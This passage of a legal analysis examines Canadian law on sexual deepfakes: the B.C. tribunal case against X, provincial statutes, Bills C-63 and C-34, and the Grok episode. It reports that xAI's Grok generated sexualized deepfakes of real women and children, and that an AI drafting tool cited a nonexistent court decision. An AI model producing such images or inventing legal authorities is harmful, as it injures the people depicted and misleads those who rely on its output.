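The case shows how much work the process can leave to a victim. X restricted posts promptly when TR reported them, but one account kept posting the image, so TR had to keep watching for it. TR had no lawyer and had difficulty serving documents on X. TR also used AI to help draft a reply that quoted a passage from a court decision that did not exist. Regehr refused to compensate TR for the time spent on the case, and the penalty went to the provincial government.

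X then asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the decision. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that blocking an image only within Canada was not enough (B.C. government, 2025).

TR also applied for a second $100,000 penalty, which Regehr refused on 2 November 2026. This time X had filed much more evidence, including an expert's opinion that the image was not illegal in the United States. Regehr accepted that X had still not complied with the strict terms of the order, but found that it had made "every reasonable effort" to do so by blocking the image in Canada. Steacy (2026) reported in *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* that the decision relied on comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' power to make their own laws. Regehr also refused X's request for about US$119,000 in legal fees from TR, partly because such an order could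 discourage other victims.

News reports differ on what happened to the first penalty. The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined…* (2026) reported that Regehr reversed it. According to Steacy's more detailed account, the November decision dealt only with the second penalty, and no court ruling on the first had appeared. Steacy's account seems more likely, because TR had applied for an additional penalty and X had challenged the first one in court.

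The November ruling brings the B.C. system close to Bill C-63, which would also have required platforms to block images only in Canada. But the largest penalty under the B.C. Act is $100,000 per order, less than X says it spent on lawyers for the second round. The maximum for a violation of Bill C-63 would have been at least $10 million.

### Other provinces

Victims elsewhere have fewer or less certain options. Manitoba's statute expressly covers fakes that are reasonably convincing. Alberta has had a law on intimate images since 2017, but Marck (2026) explained in *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes* that it provides no fast-track protection order and no express power to make platforms remove images. Victims there must go through ordinary civil proceedings or rely on a platform's own reporting tools.

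In September 2026 Nova Scotia's government announced legislation to protect people from intimate images created or altered with AI, according to Global News' *Nova Scotia to expand protections for people affected by AI-generated intimate images*. The opposition NDP had complained that existing law gave victims of AI-generated images no way to protect themselves in court, and had proposed its own bill.

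Ontario's government tabled a broader measure on 16 November 2026, in a bill that also deals with long-term care and child welfare. The measure would let victims sue for compensation and seek court orders to delete images, and it would create a faster process for removing images from online platforms. Jess Dixon, a government member who championed the change, said it would cover deepfakes, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario tables law to more quickly deal with intimate image abuse* (2026). Because victims would apply to a court instead of an online tribunal, the measure's value will depend heavily on how fast and cheap the new process is.

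### Which route suits which victim

| | Section 162.1 before July 2026 | Section 162.1 now | Bill C-63 (never law) | B.C. Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic images** | No, according to two trial judges | Yes, if likely to be mistaken for real | Yes, if reasonably convincing | Yes if altered; less clear if generated from scratch |
| **Near nudity** | No | Yes, for fakes | Probably not | Yes |
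| **Who must act** | Police and prosecutors | Police and prosecutors | The platform, after a flag or its own discovery | The victim applies; the sharer, platforms and search engines must obey orders |
| **Standard of proof** | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt; more likely than not for deletion | Reasonable grounds to believe; only reasonable suspicion about consent | More likely than not |
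| **Speed** | No deadline | Deletion within 48 hours of a court order | Blocking within 24 hours of a flag | Faster than court, but no 24-hour rule |
| **Main remedy** | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison; deletion | Blocking in Canada | Removal orders; up to $75,000 from the tribunal |

A victim who does not know who uploaded a fake should usually try to get it removed first. Bill C-63 would have suited this situation best, because a flag would have started the platform's 24-hour deadline without anyone naming a suspect. Today the victim can use the platform's reporting form and, in British Columbia, ask the tribunal for an order against the platform. Police may be able to trace the account, but that takes time, and a claim for damages is of little use until the uploader is identified.

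If the victim can identify the uploader as a classmate, the law now offers much more. The victim can report the classmate to police for posting the fake, or for threatening to, if this happened after the new law took effect. In British Columbia the victim can also ask for damages and an order to destroy every copy. A civil claim is easier to prove than a criminal charge and leaves the victim in control, but a student may have no money to pay damages. Some victims will not want a prosecution. Laidlaw, who co-chaired the government's expert group, told CP24 that many people "just want it quickly taken down".

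Jurisdiction may be an issue if a classmate has moved away. One case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal involved a man outside the province who had posted a video on OnlyFans. The tribunal had to consider where sharing an image online legally takes place, and noted that few decisions had addressed the point.

Orders are hardest to enforce against foreign platforms. A large company such as X, which takes part in Canadian proceedings, can probably be persuaded to block a fake in Canada, but a deepfake site with no staff or assets in the country may ignore an order. The victim's best option may then be to ask the tribunal to have search engines delist the page, which makes the image harder to find but leaves it online.

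## Whether the bill was Canada's main answer to sexual deepfakes

Few people explicitly called Bill C-63 Canada's main answer to sexual deepfakes. Emily Laidlaw, a member of the government's expert group, came closest in June 2024, telling the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that the bill was "the number one avenue to address illegal sexually explicit content". But Laidlaw had helped to develop the bill, and the phrase covers child abuse material and real intimate images as well as fakes. The government presented the bill as a response to online harms in general. CTV News' report on the launch mentioned deepfakes, alongside "revenge porn", as an example of content that platforms would have had to remove.

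### Why supporters preferred platform rules

Laidlaw's main reason was speed, because courts are slow and expensive, while a regulator could order a platform to block an image. Chloe Rourke, a recent McGill law graduate, told the Heritage committee that whoever shares a deepfake is harder to identify than someone who shares a real recording, because anyone can make a fake anonymously. A real recording comes from a particular time and place, and often from a particular partner, which narrows the search. Rourke added that even a conviction leaves the image online and only the platforms can take it down. Keita Szemok-Uto, a lawyer who had studied deepfake pornography, said that no existing law protected victims adequately and that Bill C-63 was beginning to address this.

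Suzie Dunn of Dalhousie University made a similar argument after the bill had died. *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (Taylor, 2026) quoted her as saying that platform regulation would be among the more effective laws because civil and criminal cases deal only with "individual instances". She also said that British Columbia's tribunal can take weeks or months to issue an order. Suzanne Zaccour of the National Association of Women and the Law told MPs that victims mainly want the picture gone.

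These are good arguments for a removal rule, but they don't show that removal is enough. Vivek Krishnamurthy, another member of the expert group, told the Heritage committee that the bill dealt with "one part of the distribution challenge". In November 2024 the committee recommended that platforms be required to remove sexual deepfakes or face penalties, and that Parliament add deepfakes to the Criminal Code's definition of an intimate image. Bill C-63 was the leading federal proposal for getting fakes taken down, but it would have left the intimate-image offence unchanged.

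### The Conservative alternative and the provinces

In September 2024, Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner proposed changing that offence. Her private member's bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-412* (2024), would also have required platforms to put the interests of minors first. In remarks published by openparliament.ca, she said it would close the deepfake loophole and give police and victims more tools to stop online harassment. She wanted the government to adopt her bill, keep the part of Bill C-63 on reporting child abuse material, and drop the rest. She complained that Bill C-63 would let technology companies influence their own duties for years while victims waited.

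Rempel Garner was right that an amendment could close the gap in the criminal law, as Bill C-16 later did. She told Taylor that the government could have done this long before. But when she described Bill C-412 in the House, she mentioned no deadline for platforms to remove an image, so a victim of an anonymous harasser might have gained little from it. Bills C-63 and C-412 dealt with different problems, and Parliament could have passed both.

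Some provinces had also acted first. British Columbia's intimate-images law came into force a month before the federal government tabled Bill C-63. But protection varied by province, while a federal duty would have applied to large platforms wherever in Canada the victim lived.

### Objections to the removal rules

Suppose a viewer mistakes an adult performer for a former classmate and flags her video in good faith as a deepfake. Bill C-63 would have required the operator to block the video within 24 hours, because an honest mistake is not a ground for dismissing a flag. The performer's right to make representations might have restored her video, but not the income she lost in the meantime. Blocking first is still defensible, because an operator can restore a wrongly blocked video but cannot recall the copies that other users have made of a fake. A short, fixed deadline for the operator's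 decision would have made the rule fairer to performers in her position.

Small websites are harder to regulate than large platforms. Krishnamurthy told the Heritage committee that large platforms are like elephants, which cannot hide from the law, while small sites are like mice, which move around in the dark and multiply. Designating a small site would have had little effect if its operator had no staff or money in Canada. Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia suggested that the regulator could help small platforms that users abuse, and that a broader bill could shut down sites built to produce deepfakes. Dianne Lalonde said that one of the biggest deepfake sites was taken down in the United Kingdom after deepfakes became a crime there. This is only one case, but it suggests that criminal law may sometimes work better than a removal duty against specialist sites.

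Krishnamurthy described encrypted messaging as a primary route for this kind of content but agreed with leaving it out of the bill. Laidlaw proposed a compromise that would protect private conversations but give operators duties over the features around messages, such as complaint tools and suspicious friend requests. This could help against an extortionist who contacts a stranger, but it would do less about a group chat of classmates unless one of them complained.

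Tworek also told the committee that companies making generative AI would have a duty to act responsibly, but this was not true of stand-alone image generators, which Bill C-63 did not cover. The duty to remove fakes made with these tools would have fallen on the platforms where customers posted them.

The remaining objection is that the government agreed to separate the hate provisions only a month before the bill died. An earlier split would probably have given the removal rules a better chance. It would not have ended the opposition, because the Online Harms Act itself covered content that foments hatred, and the Conservatives also objected to creating a new regulator.

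### What Grok produced

The Grok episode shows how the removal rules might have worked in an emergency. Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, a sister company of X. People can use it privately, through its own app or inside X, or they can tag @Grok in a public thread and get a public reply. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images, including other users' photos. Many people used Grok's editing tools to sexualize pictures of real women and children.

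Estimates of the number of images vary widely. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) collects several of them:

- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children.
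- News reports put the total for roughly the same period at 1.8 million.
- AI Forensics, another non-profit, analyzed over 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas. More than half contained people in minimal attire, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, having identified them as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

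The first two figures are worldwide estimates of images generated, while X's figure counts only posts that Canadian users reported and X judged to break its rules, so the gap between them does not show that X ignored millions of Canadian reports. The commissioner's office took no position on the total. None of these figures shows how many images would have met the definition in Bill C-63, because "sexualized" is broader than "nude".

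Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne was already investigating X over the use of personal information to train AI. In January 2026 he widened the investigation to cover the deepfakes and xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). The findings came out on 11 June, the day after the government tabled Bill C-34.

Both companies argued that users were responsible for the pictures they requested. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found that even a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information. It also found that the companies had broken federal privacy law by using such information without valid consent, and faulted them for taking more than ten days to introduce technical limits after they learned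 of the problem.

The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show their safeguards worked. The companies refused but agreed to other measures, including annual outside audits. The office considered the case unresolved because they had not shown that the new safeguards were effective. In a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Dufresne said the case showed the need for powers to issue orders and impose penalties.

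### How Bill C-63 would have applied to Grok

Bill C-63 would not have covered many of these pictures. Its definition did not include a fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini, and a large share of the AI Forensics sample showed people in minimal clothing. The bill would have covered a convincing fake nude, and X, with about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, would almost certainly have been large enough to be regulated under it.

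The removal duty would have applied whether a human or a chatbot had posted the picture. Any user could have flagged it, and X would have had 24 hours to block it. X would also have had to notify and hear from the "user" who posted it, but it is less clear who that would have been. The image appears under @Grok, an account that xAI runs and describes as "like any other user account on X". On that basis, xAI would have been the user, and the person who typed the request would have had no right to be heard. But X argued to the privacy commissioner that the person giving the instruction determines what Grok posts, which suggests that this person would have been the user.

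The first reading fits the wording better, because the requester posted only an instruction. That reading would rarely have caused injustice, but a woman who asked @Grok for a nude picture of herself and wanted it public might have been unable to contest its removal.

The removal duty would not have covered images made privately in Grok's own app until someone posted them on a regulated service. Even for public posts, flagging pictures one by one would have been a poor response to a tool that was producing thousands an hour worldwide. Changing the tool, as xAI began to do on 8 January, mattered more.

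Bill C-63's broader duty to act responsibly could have helped here, because X would have had to reduce its users' exposure to harmful content, including content generated by a chatbot, and publish a risk assessment. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, and xAI had not assessed the public @Grok account separately. If a regulator had reviewed those judgments before the crisis, it might have challenged them.

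### What Bill C-34 keeps and changes

Bill C-34 keeps the core of the earlier removal procedure. Operators of regulated social media services would have to block the same two categories of sexual content in Canada within 24 hours, and both the poster and the flagger could make representations and ask for reconsideration. It still excludes private messages. The main differences for a victim of a sexual deepfake are these:

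| | Bill C-63 | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test for a fake** | Presents a person in a "reasonably convincing manner" | Shows an identifiable person and is "likely to be mistaken" for a recording of them |
| **Near nudity** | Probably not covered | Covered |
| **Complaint to the regulator** | Possible without flagging first | Only after best efforts with the operator |
| **Chatbots** | No separate duties | Must reduce the risk of giving users harmful content |
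| **Labels on synthetic content** | No general duty | Required for some realistic content |
| **Maximum administrative penalty** | 6% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater | 3% or $10 million, whichever is greater |
| **Maximum fine on indictment** | 8% or $25 million, whichever is greater | 5% or $20 million, whichever is greater |

The new definition, in the text published by the House of Commons of Canada, fixes two problems with the old one. The words "identifiable person" exclude pictures of people who do not exist, and "nearly nude" would cover at least some of the Grok images. People will still argue over how much clothing takes a picture outside the definition.

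Bill C-16 also uses the phrase "likely to be mistaken", which creates the same difficulty. According to Taylor, the Canadian Bar Association warned MPs studying the bill that the phrase could exclude deepfakes set in unrealistic scenes, such as a person posed naked with an imaginary animal. Viewers would know the scene was not real but might still believe they were seeing the victim's body.

Labels could add to this problem, because a poster might argue that nobody could mistake a labelled fake for a real recording. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that social media services would have to label synthetic content that meets criteria set by regulation, where reasonable. An amendment saying that the test concerns the depiction itself would remove the doubt.

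The chatbot duties would probably cover Grok, because it holds conversations as well as generating images. They would not cover most nudify sites, because the bill defines a chatbot as a system that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Cabinet could regulate other online services that pose a significant risk to children, but those services' duties would concern child safety and transparency, so they would do little for an adult whose picture someone had put through a nudify site. The 24-hour rule would not apply to chatbots either, so its use would still depend on whether an image had reached a social media service.

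For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum administrative penalty would fall from $120 million to $60 million. Osler says the calculation would include revenue from a company's whole corporate group, which in X's case now includes SpaceX. privacylawyer.ca's *"Online Harms" is back* (2026) gives the maximum administrative penalty as 5 per cent or $20 million, but Osler lists those figures as the maximum fine for offences.

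The justice minister's Charter Statement, tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October 2026, lists freedom of expression among the rights that Bill C-34 may affect, along with liberty, equality and protection against unreasonable searches. Such a statement is not a legal opinion that a bill is constitutional. According to privacylawyer.ca, users would have only a "limited ability" to dispute a takedown under the removal rules. A performer whose video a viewer wrongly flagged would therefore face much the same problem as under Bill C-63.

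### The American 48-hour rule

The United States passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires social media companies to remove sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a report. Michelle Abel of the National Council of Women of Canada cited it as a model in April 2026, telling Taylor that Canada needed "something more immediate". Canada had no general removal deadline at the time, but Bill C-63 would have set one of 24 hours. In Claire's hypothetical case, the American deadline would have been Thursday morning instead of Wednesday.

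The Act also had support from both American parties, which strengthens the argument that Canada's removal rules would have been easier to pass on their own.

It is too early to judge whether the American rule works, because platforms have had to comply only since May 2026. Judging it later will also be difficult. Krishnamurthy told the Heritage committee that measuring such a law requires knowing both how much illegal content platforms remove and how much exists. Bill C-34 would require operators to publish how many flags they receive and how quickly they act. Those figures would help measure removals, but images that nobody reports would remain hard to count.

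### The bill's progress in Parliament

By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on Bill C-34 and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed.

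Most of the argument has been about other parts of the bill. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has criticized the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which would require millions of people to verify their age. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes a digital-rights group's testimony about age checks, the regulator's independence and the protection of users' rights. The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate, although the bill would not require platforms to remove hate speech. The removal rules are again tied to more disputed measures, but those disputes are less likely to stop the bill because the government has a majority.

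Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the age ban until the Digital Safety Commission can review platforms' safety plans, MediaPolicy.ca reported. Laidlaw also wants the bill to state that those plans must cover content moderation and the systems that recommend posts. Moderation and recommendation systems could both affect how widely a deepfake spreads before anyone flags it.

The regulator would need time to start work after the bill passed. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quoted a Conservative MP who said the government expected to need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission and make rules. If Parliament passes the bill in early 2027, a victim may have to wait until 2028 to complain to the Commission.
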